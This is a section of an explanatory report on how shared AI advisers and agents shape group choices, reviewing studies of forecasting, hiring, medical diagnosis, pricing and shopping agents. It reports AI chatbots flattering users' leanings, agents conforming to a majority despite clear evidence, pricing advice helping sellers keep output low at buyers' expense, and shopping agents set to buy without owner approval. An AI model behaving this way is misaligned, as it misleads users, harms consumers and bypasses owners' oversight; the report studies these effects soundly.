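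In other choices, people gain from agreeing. Suppose 1,000 friends and colleagues choose between two messaging apps. App X is worth 10 points to each user plus 0.02 for every person on it, and app Y is worth 12 plus 0.02 per person. If they split evenly, the average value is 21. An assistant that recommends the worse app to all of them raises it to 30, and one that recommends the better app raises it to 32. Agreement therefore matters far more here than picking the better app. Recommending the worse app would also be hard to undo, because someone who moves to Y alone drops from 30 points to about 12.

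## What has been measured in groups and markets

The models in the previous section predict that a shared adviser will help or harm a group depending on how much weight people give it and how its errors relate to theirs. Measurements can fill in some of these unknowns. Studies need to test separately whether people who use an AI become more alike and whether the group does worse. Experiments can show whether either effect is possible, and records of everyday behavior help establish whether it has already happened.

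### People who lean in opposite directions

Chatbots might make people's decisions more different rather than more alike, because they tend to agree with whoever is asking, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested its effect on 1,510 American adults. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to save, how much to give a stranger, or how much tax someone owes. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes.

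The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the person's leaning. Yet it reduced the gap between the average choices of people with opposite leanings from 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot by 0.22, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

A second chatbot had instructions to be more supportive, and 77% of its arguments favoured the person's leaning. It reduced the gap by only 0.03, which could be due to chance. Flattery therefore works against convergence, but even the more flattering chatbot didn't push people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery, discount it, and still pick up useful information.

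The ordinary chatbot also made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on questions with a right answer, so convergence did no harm there. Convergence is harder to judge on questions of taste. If people who disagree about how much to give a stranger move closer together, they may have thought of something new or given up a real difference in what they want.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured the distance between the two sides' averages, so the result doesn't show whether people on the same side became more alike. It also provides little evidence about political polarisation, because few of the decisions were political. The chatbot widened the gap with near statistical significance in only one task, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. That is the task most like shopping, but with 30 tasks, chance alone would produce one or two such results.

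### Better stories that resemble each other

AI assistance can improve individual people's creative work while making their collective output less varied. The best-known demonstration is *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser. Writers who could get ideas from a language model produced short stories that readers rated more highly, and less creative writers gained the most. But the stories were more similar to each other.

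Later work suggests that the loss of variety depends on when people use the AI. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a preregistered study that compared each metaphor with the average of the others written under the same conditions. Metaphors were more alike when the AI supplied the ideas. When people thought of the metaphors themselves and the AI only refined them, they stayed almost as varied as without AI. People writing in their second language produced more varied metaphors than native speakers, but this advantage lasted only when people kept generating the ideas.

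An AI can also strengthen a bias that people already have. In experiments that Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot published in 2024, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, and leaned slightly towards "sad". An AI trained on their answers leaned further in the same direction, and new participants who saw the AI's answers became more biased. This is both convergence and harm, and it resembles the loop in which an adviser learns from people it has influenced. However, the researchers trained that AI on a single biased task, so the effect may differ in size for a general chatbot.

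### Groups that include both people and AI

Models are often accurate but make similar mistakes, while people are less accurate but make more varied ones, so combining them can improve a group's performance. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts of groups with 2 to 16 members, which found that mixed groups outperformed all-human and all-model groups.

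The averaging formula shows how this can happen. Suppose people's estimates of a phone's life have an error variance of 100 and are independent. Models' estimates have a variance of only 25, but their errors correlate at 0.8 with each other and are unrelated to people's:

| Group of eight | Variance of the group's average |
|---|---|
| Eight models | 20.6 |
| Eight people | 12.5 |
| Four of each | 11.6 |

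The people in the mixed group must form their estimates without the models' help. If they copy the models first, their estimates only repeat the models' estimates less accurately.

An AI can also help a group without recommending anything. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which 138 groups of three chose the best of several job candidates by online chat. Each member had some information that everyone shared and some that the others couldn't see. Groups in this situation often discuss what everybody already knows and miss the best candidate. A language model, which didn't know the answer, summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and argued against the group's favourite. With its help, 56.5% of groups agreed on the best candidate, compared with 32.6% without.

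Groups helped by the model also exchanged more messages signalling agreement. Members revealed significantly more information about the best candidate when the model addressed the whole group, and they repeated shared information less often when it messaged them individually. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the model also favoured one candidate.

### Medical students and lung scans

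*Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how an AI changes the variety of people's mistakes. At a Chinese teaching hospital, 336 medical students judged whether growths in 30 chest scans were cancerous. Surgery or three years of follow-up had established the right answers. Some students had an AI's assessment during a short training session, some during the test, some during both and some during neither. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

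He and colleagues then simulated committees by drawing three students at random from the same group and taking their majority verdict. They compared the committees' accuracy with what it would have been if the students' errors had been independent:

| When students had the AI | One student | Committee of three | Committee if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 68% | 70% | 76% |
| Training only | 71% | 73% | 80% |
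| Test only | 75% | 83% | 85% |
| Both | 81% | 89% | 91% |

Sharing an AI during the test brought the committees closer to independence, even though everyone saw the same assessments, including the five wrong ones. The students had attended the same lecture, and their errors were already very alike without the AI. Without the AI at any stage, committees wrongly diagnosed cancer in 42% of harmless cases. The AI corrected much of this shared error, and the students didn't simply adopt its mistakes instead, since they disagreed with it about two thirds of the time when it was wrong. Committees that had the AI throughout were more accurate than the AI itself.

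He and colleagues also counted, for each student's errors, how many others in the group had made the same one. The average fell from 47 without the AI to 26 when students had it only during the test. Part of this drop occurred because the group made fewer errors, which left fewer to share. If errors had been independent and every scan equally hard, the figures would have been about 27 and 21. The overlap was 1.8 times the expected figure without the AI and 1.2 times with it, so the students' errors also became more varied.

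Measures of accuracy do not show one harm. Students who had the AI only during the test became more cautious about diagnosing cancer, and their committees missed 22% of cancers, compared with 18% for committees without the AI. Only committees of students who had the AI in both phases missed fewer, at 9%.

The AI may have made errors more alike among students who used it only in training. Their committees fell 7 points short of what independent errors would give, compared with 6 points for students who never had the AI. A second experiment with 240 students found a similar one-point difference. He and colleagues report these differences as statistically significant, but their tests used 5,000 repeated draws of committees from the same students. Drawing more committees doesn't remove the uncertainty from having only 84 students in a group and 30 scans.

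The experiments covered only beginners and one specialised tool, and real doctors would discuss a difficult case. Still, they show that a shared adviser can make a group's errors less alike when people share errors to begin with and keep checking the advice.

### Sellers who receive the same price advice

Competing sellers can gain at their customers' expense by behaving alike. *Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues, 2025) tested whether biased advice can lead them to do so.

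In the first experiment, 107 people played sellers for ten rounds in groups of three that changed every round. Each chose a price between 10 and 100. The seller with the lowest price earned that amount, and the other two earned nothing. Any price above 10 gives the other sellers a reason to undercut it, so competition should drive prices down to 10. Some players received price recommendations that averaged 55. They knew whether everyone in their group had the same recommendation or each had a different one.

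Giving each player a different recommendation raised starting prices by about 7 points, a borderline result, while giving all players the same one did not raise them. Prices then fell in both groups, to around 17 with common advice and 20 with individual advice. Players without advice stayed at an average of about 33, though a few very high prices pulled this up. The advice therefore did not keep prices high for long. A common recommendation may even have made undercutting easier, because players knew which number their rivals had seen.

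The players didn't ignore the advice completely. They priced above an individual recommendation in only 3.6% of cases, compared with the 10.8% expected if their prices had been unrelated to it. Rebholz and colleagues describe the recommendation as a soft upper limit.

In the second experiment, 129 people chose how much to produce, and the market price fell as total output rose. The numbers fit a simple market in which the price is 99 minus total output and production costs nothing. With three competing sellers, each should produce 24.75 units, which gives a price of 24.75 and a profit of about 613 each. If all three cut output by a third, to 16.5 units, each earns about 817 and buyers pay twice the price, 49.5 per unit.

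This time, players whose biased advice favoured low output kept producing less than the competitive amount and earned more than they would have under competition. Individual advice to produce the competitive amount helped players settle there. It isn't certain why biased advice worked only in the second experiment, because the two differed in several ways. In the first, groups changed every round, and a seller who held a high price earned nothing when someone undercut it. In the second, groups stayed together, the advice responded to what rivals had just produced, and a seller who produced slightly too little still made money.

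The participants played for small bonuses, but in 2024 the US government accused a real company, RealPage, of something similar. Its software used competitors' data to recommend rents to many large landlords, which the government said helped them raise rents together. Such advice could be excellent for each landlord who follows it, so a study of users alone would find no harm.

### Forecasters after ChatGPT

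Forecasting websites record thousands of people's predictions and the outcomes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) used 568 yes-or-no questions from one of these sites, Metaculus, to look for the influence of AI. Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, models from around 2024, for the probability of each event, then calculated each model's error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from its forecast. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the averaging formula, the three models together were equivalent to only about 1.2 independent forecasters.

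Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research, but the comparison may be misleading. When an unlikely event happens, everyone who thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction, whether or not they share a source. Suppose two people independently pick random probabilities, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, for questions where half the answers turn out to be yes. Their errors correlate at 0.86, because both are measured against the same outcome. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

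To see whether the models' errors had spread to people, Spiro took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. For each, Spiro compared the Metaculus community's last forecast before that month with its first one after 1 February 2023, using this formula:

change in forecast = a + b × (outcome − old forecast) + d × (models' forecast − old forecast)

The term with b accounts for people and models both getting closer to the truth as evidence arrives. The number d is the share of the distance to the models' forecast that people covered for other reasons. Spiro's estimate of d was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.027 to 0.073. At that estimate, if the models' forecast was 10 points higher than the community's, the community's forecast moved up by about a quarter of a point for those other reasons, which could be chance.

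With 179 questions, the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small, so some influence remains possible. But according to the interval, the community moved at most about 7% of the way towards the models. If its members were otherwise independent, a very large crowd that gave 7% of its weight to one common source would still be equivalent to nearly 190 independent judges.

The timing limits the result more than the sample size does. The second forecast came only about two months after ChatGPT's launch, and the models whose errors Spiro measured didn't exist yet. Forecasters also had little reason to copy AI, because they were more accurate. Their *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome (lower is better), was 0.084, about half the best model's 0.161.

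That has since changed. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in spring 2025, but by spring 2026 the gap had almost closed. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion on a different set of questions, although its human forecasts date from 2024 and needed statistical adjustment. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, language models already forecast better than the average member of the public. Forecasters now have good reason to give an AI's forecast a lot of weight, so Spiro's result can't be used to predict what they do today.

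Spiro also found that, across five subjects, the average errors of models and people correlated at 0.87 on questions resolved before ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that the models had learned biases people already had. This overlap matters because, in the earlier example of 10,000 people estimating a phone's life, a shared adviser made the crowd less accurate once the correlation between its errors and people's shared error exceeded 0.73.

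But the 0.87 doesn't estimate that correlation, because it comes from only five averages. The averages for people and models also contain the same outcomes, so if unusually few predictions about technology came true in those years, both would look too optimistic about technology. After ChatGPT appeared, the correlation fell to −0.28. The drop may mostly reflect a comparison between different questions, rather than people moving away from the models, because Spiro reports a single set of errors for the models, and 199 of the 259 questions behind this analysis came from the earlier period.

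### The same applicants, rejected repeatedly

The clearest sign of sameness in real decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Applicants played short computer games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks, and the company pymetrics used a model built for each position to recommend them or not. Positions received about 2,400 applications on average, so a recruiter would probably never look at someone the model hadn't recommended.

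Of people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If every position had independently rejected that share, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected from all of them, as would about one in 6,000 of those who applied to ten. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and still found that repeated rejection was significantly more common than it would be if rejections were independent.

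Pymetrics had 42 models that more than one company used, but few people applied to two companies that used the same model. More often, different models scored the same information, because pymetrics kept an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days.

Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to score about 940 applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant got recommendations from at least 52 models, so applicants could escape repeated rejection by applying widely. In simulated applications to a plausible range of jobs, people needed 25 applications to reduce their chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

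It is less clear that the shared supplier caused the extra rejections, because employers who judged people separately would also tend to reject the same weak applicants. To check this, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejections were about as common as expected if rejections were statistically independent. However, the experimenters had designed the applications to be equally attractive, and the analysis treated applications as coming from the same person if they shared traits such as name, race and gender. The invented applicants therefore had no lasting differences in ability that could lead employers to reject the same people. Employers deciding separately about real applicants could still reject the same people more often than expected by chance.

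Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of how good the applicants were. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, says in Smith (2026, *Q&A*) that the paper contains no causal evidence. The records show that the same people were often rejected everywhere, but they can't show how many would have done better with separate suppliers.

The harm is also disputed. Hedden and Raghavan question why passing the first screening matters, as opposed to getting a job. If employers fill the same number of positions with or without a shared supplier, sharing one mostly changes who goes without a job. Someone who fails everywhere may still suffer more than several people who each fail once, since long unemployment damages health and future prospects. The pymetrics records end at the recommendation, so they don't show who was hired.

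There is stronger evidence of unequal treatment. American guidelines call for closer scrutiny when one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. No racial group fell below this threshold across all positions combined. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions fell below it for Black applicants, and these positions received about a quarter of their applications.

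### Where AI users go on the web

If assistants sent everyone to the same few websites, browsing records could show it. In *Beyond Search*, a preliminary draft, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) recorded the browsing of 308 American internet users from May 2025. They measured the concentration of the websites a person visited after asking a question, using the sum of the squared shares, as in the Netflix experiment. Concentration was practically the same when people asked an AI as when the same people used a search engine. In the five minutes after a question, it was 0.639 for AI and 0.644 for search. Over whole browsing sessions, it was 0.634 for AI and 0.630 for search.

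Gholami and colleagues also studied a larger panel of internet users, 4,394 of whom began to use an AI regularly between August 2023 and January 2024. These people visited more distinct websites each week after they started. They may have started using the AI because they had a complicated task that required more browsing, so the AI didn't necessarily cause the increase.

Both results describe the variety in one person's browsing, so neither shows whether different people end up on the same websites. Suppose 100 people each visit four websites equally often, so each person's concentration is 0.25. If they all visit the same four, the concentration across the whole group is also 0.25, but if no two people share a website, it is 0.0025. A measure taken person by person is the same for both groups. It also doesn't count people who buy the recommended phone without clicking a link in the answer.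 Gholami and colleagues have the addresses of the pages each participant opened, so they could compare where different people go after asking similar questions.

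## When the assistant makes the choice itself

An *AI agent*, an assistant that can act as well as answer, can order a phone itself. If it buys phone A unless its owner cancels, phone A has become a default in the full sense. The follow rate then depends on whether the owner notices the order and cancels in time, not on whether the advice is convincing.

Suppose half of all buyers let an agent choose their phone, the agent picks phone A for 70% of them, and 30% of buyers would have chosen phone A themselves. If no one overrides the agent, phone A gains 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 20 percentage points of market share. If a tenth of the buyers who used the agent cancel its choice, regardless of what it picked, and choose for themselves, phone A still gains 18 points. With the same figures, a recommendation as persuasive as a chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles gained phone A about 7.7 points.

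Delegation also removes the moment when people use what they know. The buyer whose sister's phone A died would ignore a recommendation for that model. If an agent orders it automatically, the buyer can avoid it only by having told the agent about the sister's phone beforehand or by catching the order before it ships.

### Agents that buy and book

OpenAI launched dots, its always-on AI agents, in September 2026 to compete with Meta's assistant Muse (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). Dots on personal accounts first required OpenAI's Pro plan, which starts at $100, but in December OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States can approve a dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Muse also buys products with the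 user's approval, and Amazon's Buy for Me completes orders from other shops on request (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026, *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*).

Guo and colleagues already call this delegation, because the agent rather than the shopper compares the products. As long as the shopper still has to approve the pick, it is only a suggested default, but the shopper now accepts or rejects one phone instead of choosing among five.

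Some of an agent's choices take effect without approval. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot watches several websites for apartments that match its owner's budget and preferences. The owner decides which apartment to rent, but never sees the ones the dot passed over.

Developers can also remove the final approval with a few lines of instructions. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes an experiment that ranked a shopping agent's actions in order: recommend, shortlist, add to the cart, check out, purchase. The instructions said the user wanted a completed purchase and no interruptions unless truly necessary. As a safeguard, a second, cheaper model read the user's stated concern and the product information. If these didn't justify buying, the agent had to stop and ask for confirmation.

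Letting the agent decide may prevent some buying mistakes. In the model by Guo and colleagues, shoppers who compare two products give too much weight to whichever difference stands out. Suppose phone A is worth $120 more than phone B to a buyer and costs $100 more. If the price difference stands out and the buyer overweights it by a quarter, it feels like $125. The buyer then chooses B and is $20 worse off, even though the assistant ranked A first. An agent that knew the buyer's preferences would buy A. The model assumes that agents do know them, and it allows sellers to change their prices in response, which can leave shoppers paying more.

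### How well agents match their owners' tastes

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, compared agents given information about a person with agents given none. Their first study used profiles that 1,000 American Facebook users had shared with a research project between 2007 and 2012. For each user, the researchers took 100 pages the user followed, such as those of musicians, brands or newspapers, and grouped them into 50 pairs. GPT-4o, by now an old model, chose one page from each pair. The generic agent had no information about the user. The personalised agent had the user's age and gender, ten other pages the user followed, and a 20-line profile based on the user's status updates.

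For comparison, the researchers picked one page from each pair at random. The user already followed both pages, so neither agent could choose something the user had no interest in. A difference from the random picks shows which of the user's interests the agent favoured, but not how the user would have chosen between the two pages.

In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 items from each of three catalogues, one of 150 films, one of 150 books and one of 150 podcasts. Agents running on GPT-5-mini then picked the same number of items from the same catalogues. This time the personalised agent had a profile based on the person's ChatGPT history.

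Matz and colleagues measured how distinctive the choices were by how unpopular the chosen items were with other people. They also measured how varied each person's choices were, first by topic and then by the kind of people the items appeal to. The table gives the differences between the agents' choices and the comparison choices, in standard deviations:

| | Facebook pages, generic agent | Facebook pages, personalised agent | Catalogues, generic agent | Catalogues, personalised agent |
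|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Variety of topics | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | about 0 |
| Variety of appeal | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

Generic agents chose more popular items in both studies, and by a very large margin in the second. This is partly unavoidable for an agent that knows nothing about the person, as it is for a recommender with little data. Personalised agents kept choices more distinctive, and in the second study their choices were even less mainstream than people's own. But they tended to narrow the range of items each person got.

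Agents' lists can also be as unusual as their owners' on average without reflecting the individual owners. People who made unusual choices themselves were generally no more likely to get unusual lists. Agents matched people better in this respect when they could see what a person had chosen in the same catalogue, but they then narrowed the choices more. They also narrowed choices more when they picked items one at a time, as an assistant that picks a film every Friday would, than when they picked them all at once.

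The same experiment tested a much weaker intervention, in which people chose for themselves from a catalogue shown in random order, in an order set by a generic ChatGPT, or in an order ChatGPT had tailored to them. The order barely affected how distinctive or varied their choices were. It could still have changed which titles they chose, but the contrast suggests that an AI's preferences shape the final choice far more when it picks than when it only arranges the options.

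The agents' lists are an upper limit on that influence, because nobody saw them or could reject anything on them. Personalisation keeps people's choices different from one another, but people who explore less also discover fewer neglected options that others could learn about.

### Demand that changes with a model update

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop. Each page showed eight real products of one kind, such as staplers or fitness watches, in random positions. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy one that would suit a typical person. Each product's share of a model's purchases approximates its market share if everyone had that model shop for them.

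The purchases sometimes concentrated on a few products, and some brands, such as Amazon Basics and Arrow among staplers, got no sales. But the models had different favourites. Claude bought one Fitbit watch 45% of the time and the other two models bought it about 25%, so competition between agents would spread demand somewhat. The experiment had no human comparison group, so it can't show that agents concentrate demand more than people do. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) argues that agents probably will, because models reproduce average patterns from similar training data, but it offers no new measurements.

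During their study, Allouah and colleagues reran their test with the same products after Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The most popular toilet paper changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft, and a different brand of office lamp took the lead. A Fitbit watch and a washing machine each lost 25 percentage points of market share. The model's preference also shifted from products in the bottom row of the page to those in the top row. If half of all buyers had used this agent, the watch would have lost about 12 percentage points of the whole market without any change in the product, its price or what people wanted.

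Results for the other two models hardly changed over the two months between tests. Demand from agents may therefore stay stable for a while and then shift all at once, whereas people change their minds at different times.

The shop's badges and review counts also strongly affected what the agents chose. For a product with a 10% chance of being selected, an "Overall Pick" badge, which the researchers assigned at random, raised that chance to 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude and 43% with Gemini. They estimated that doubling the product's number of reviews would raise it to between 13% and 16%. So agents that never communicate can still influence each other, if their purchases lead to reviews or badges that later agents see.

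### Agents accept defaults too

An agent that fills in forms for its owner also encounters defaults, such as a pre-ticked box for a warranty. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had eight models play a game that researchers had previously run with people. Players chose among baskets of prizes and could pay to see what was in them. In some games, the default was the basket with the most prizes in total.

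People chose that basket 51% of the time when it wasn't the default and 88% when it was. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it about as often as people did when it wasn't the default, but essentially every time when it was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro responded to the default about as strongly as people did. Taking the default was usually sensible, and when there was one, the models earned about as many points as people.

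Suggestions did more harm. When a message pointed to a randomly chosen basket at the start of a game, people took it 37% of the time, while the models, all of which are now old, took it between 62% and 99% of the time. GPT-4o had matched people's earnings of about 171 points without suggestions, but with them people earned 172 points and no model earned more than 159.

Newer models also follow defaults, but the wording makes a great difference. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, in two games for groups of four. In one game, each player takes up to 30 tokens from a shared pool. In the other, the group gets a reward only if its members contribute enough. A number was already filled in, and one sentence explained it. The researchers measured how much the default raised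 the probability of choosing that number, which is the effect of a suggestion as defined for people:

| What the sentence said about the number | Shared pool | Group reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected, but you can change it | 53 points | 41 points |
| Pre-filled, and you may keep it or choose another | 70 points | 43 points |
| Shown by default, so select whatever you prefer | 42 points | 15 points |
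| Suggested by the system, so choose your preferred number | 70 points | 32 points |

For some defaults, the wording made a larger difference than the averages show. When the default was to take 26 tokens from the pool, GPT-5.4 chose 26 with 27% probability under the first wording and 88% under the second. There is no strategic reason to take 26. Tokens lose all their value once the group takes 92, so four agents that accepted this default would take 104 and earn nothing. The group does best if each takes about 11 or 12.

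The researchers switched off the GPT models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have led the models to question the default. Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that a model's response to one prompt does little to predict its response to another. A shop that rewrites one line of its checkout page could therefore change what many people's agents buy, without any decision by the agents' owners or developers.

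### Whether agents copy one another

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the music-market experiment with AI agents. It tested 13 models, each in 17 separate worlds with 720 or 1,440 agents. The agents in a world had different ages, backgrounds and musical tastes, but all ran on the same model. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly written songs, selected four, read their lyrics, and recommended as many of the four as it liked. In some worlds, agents also saw how many recommendations each song already had.

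Seeing the counts moved market shares away from what the same model's agents chose independently. On a standard measure of the difference between two sets of shares, this shift was about nine times as large as in the original human experiment, or four times as large when the list also put popular songs first. The recommendations of the first 30 agents usually predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did. In the human experiment, popularity moved closer to the songs' independent appeal over time in 15 of 16 worlds, but the agents showed no consistent correction.

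More capable models herded less. When the list put popular songs first, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while a small model, Gemma 3 4B, moved more than eight times as far. Comparisons with people are rough because the humans listened to real songs and could sample as many as they liked. The finding that agents herd more when they can see counts is more reliable because it compares agents with other agents.

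Agents also copy each other when no answer is correct. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues in which 50 agents each started with one of two random letters. The agents could see each other's letters and switch their own, and they weren't told to agree. Groups running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus always reached full agreement, while those on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. The more capable models followed the majority more closely, probably because the majority was the only information they had. But models sometimes conform despite clear evidence. In a follow-up, models that answered simple visual questions perfectly on their own began to give wrong answers when the prompt said that a group had chosen those answers.

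### AI traders and professional traders

Financial experiments suggest the opposite. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), two Federal Reserve economists reran an earlier experiment, replacing its 32 London finance professionals with four language models. Traders take turns buying or selling an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees all earlier trades and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time.

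In the first version, the price adjusts fully to each trade. It starts at 50, and one purchase raises it to 70. A trader with a bad signal should then value the asset at 50 and sell, while one with a good signal should value it at about 84 and buy. Traders always do best by following their own signals, because the price already reflects what earlier traders knew. In the second version, the price adjusts too slowly, so traders sometimes do better by copying the crowd. In the third version, the price is fixed, as it was for the queue of phone buyers.

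| Version | Professionals' decisions that followed their signal | AI traders' decisions that followed their signal |
|---|---|---|
| Price adjusts fully | 46% | 61% |
| Price adjusts slowly | 51% | 97% |
| Price stays fixed | not tested | over 99% |

The AI traders ignored their signals in at most 9% of decisions, compared with around 20% for the professionals. When the AI traders did ignore their signals, they traded against the crowd. An earlier draft by Hansen and Lee, hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, reports similar results for three of the four models, but it describes the same research, so it isn't independent confirmation.

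The AI traders were no better at learning from others. In nearly two thirds of their explanations, they calculated the asset's value from their own signal alone, ignoring earlier trades. With a slow or fixed price, copying would have been profitable in about a third of decisions, but they almost never copied. After Hansen and Lee told them when copying was best, they copied more, and their expected earnings in the slow-price version rose from 3.8 to 15 in the experiment's currency.

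The form of the agents' private information is a more likely explanation than prices for why AI traders herded so little and the music agents so much. A trader who copies the crowd pays a higher price, while an agent that copies a popular song choice does not, but the traders followed their own signals even when the price was fixed. Each trader knew exactly how accurate its signal was and had to state in advance what it would do with either signal. The music agents first had to pick four songs from a list of titles, where a popularity count was probably the most informative thing they could see. An agent buying a phone has prices and ratings to go on, which puts it somewhere between the traders and the music agents.

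Hansen and Lee count only copying earlier trades as herding and leave aside the risk that many traders use the same model. In their experiment, a computer drew each signal separately. Real traders who gave one model the same news would get the same interpretation and could all sell together without watching each other. That interpretation could also be wrong. In one variation of the experiment, a red signal meant good news and a green one bad news, the reverse of the usual association, and every trader running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought on bad news and sold on good news.

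## Ways to keep judgments independent

When every AI trader running on one model misread the same signal, no other trader could correct the mistake. A group can avoid this most directly by having some members make their judgments without the AI.

### Judging separately

People usually see an AI's advice and then decide. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie, also without seeing the AI's advice.

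For the comparison, Berger and colleagues reused ten existing datasets, with 1,229 people and 3,220 cases. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews, and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. In each dataset, people had judged cases both with and without an AI's advice. They took the judgments people had made alone, formed every possible pair of first judge and tiebreaker, and calculated how often the procedure would have produced the right answer.

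The procedure beat AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall (interval 3.73 to 5.27). The gain came from the third or so of cases in which the person and the AI disagreed:

| | Share of all cases | Right in the end, if the person sees the advice | Right in the end, if a second person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
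| AI wrong, person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who saw advice that contradicted them mostly kept their own answer. They rejected 80% of the wrong advice but adopted only 34% of the right advice. A tiebreaker has no earlier answer to defend. By these figures, in every 100 cases, tiebreakers get about 8 more right when the AI is right and about 4 more wrong when it is wrong.

Participants in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments who chose to consult a chatbot accepted about four in five of its wrong answers. They probably often consulted it because they had no firm answer of their own.

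When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people who saw the advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. When the AI was right, which was 77% of the time, the procedure was about 10 points more accurate than people who saw the advice. If the 12- and 10-point gaps stayed the same, the procedure would be less accurate overall than advice once the AI was right less than about 53% of the time.

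Judging separately doesn't guarantee independent errors. Tiebreakers were right 71% of the time when the AI was right but 47% of the time when it was wrong, which suggests that the cases that mislead the AI often mislead people too.

For a society that shares one AI, the procedure has another drawback. If people who already agree with the AI never change their minds, the final decision matches the AI's answer in about 76% of cases when people see its advice. Under the procedure, it matches in about 88%. A thousand clinics that followed the procedure with the same AI would make more uniform decisions than if they used it as an adviser. But they would have a record of what a thousand people thought before the AI could influence them. If those people kept disagreeing with the AI about one kind of lesion, the clinics could investigate.

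The procedure takes extra work because some cases need a tiebreaker. This happened in 22% of cases for book reviews and 49% for fake hotel reviews, so 100 cases would take between 122 and 149 human judgments. Hospitals could keep their most experienced doctors for the tiebreaks, because a poor tiebreaker leaves people 1 to 3 points worse off than AI advice would. On average, the procedure's advantage over advice was 8 points for the least accurate third of people and 1.9 points for the most accurate third.

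Independence isn't worth protecting when the AI is much more accurate than people, as it was with the hotel reviews. People working alone identified fake reviews 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Berger and colleagues calculate that people could have matched or beaten the procedure by following the AI more often. In four of the datasets, some people also saw explanations for the AI's advice. The procedure was more accurate than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three, and all three involved hotel reviews.

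None of this comes from a live trial. A first judge who knew a colleague would settle the hard cases might take less care, and a tiebreaker who learned which answer came from the AI would no longer be judging independently.

Someone choosing a phone at home usually has no second judge, but they could still pick a favourite before asking an assistant. Judging by the 34% figure, they would then often stick to that favourite even when the assistant suggested a better phone. Their own choice would be somewhat worse, but the sales figures would still reflect what they know, so other buyers could learn from it.

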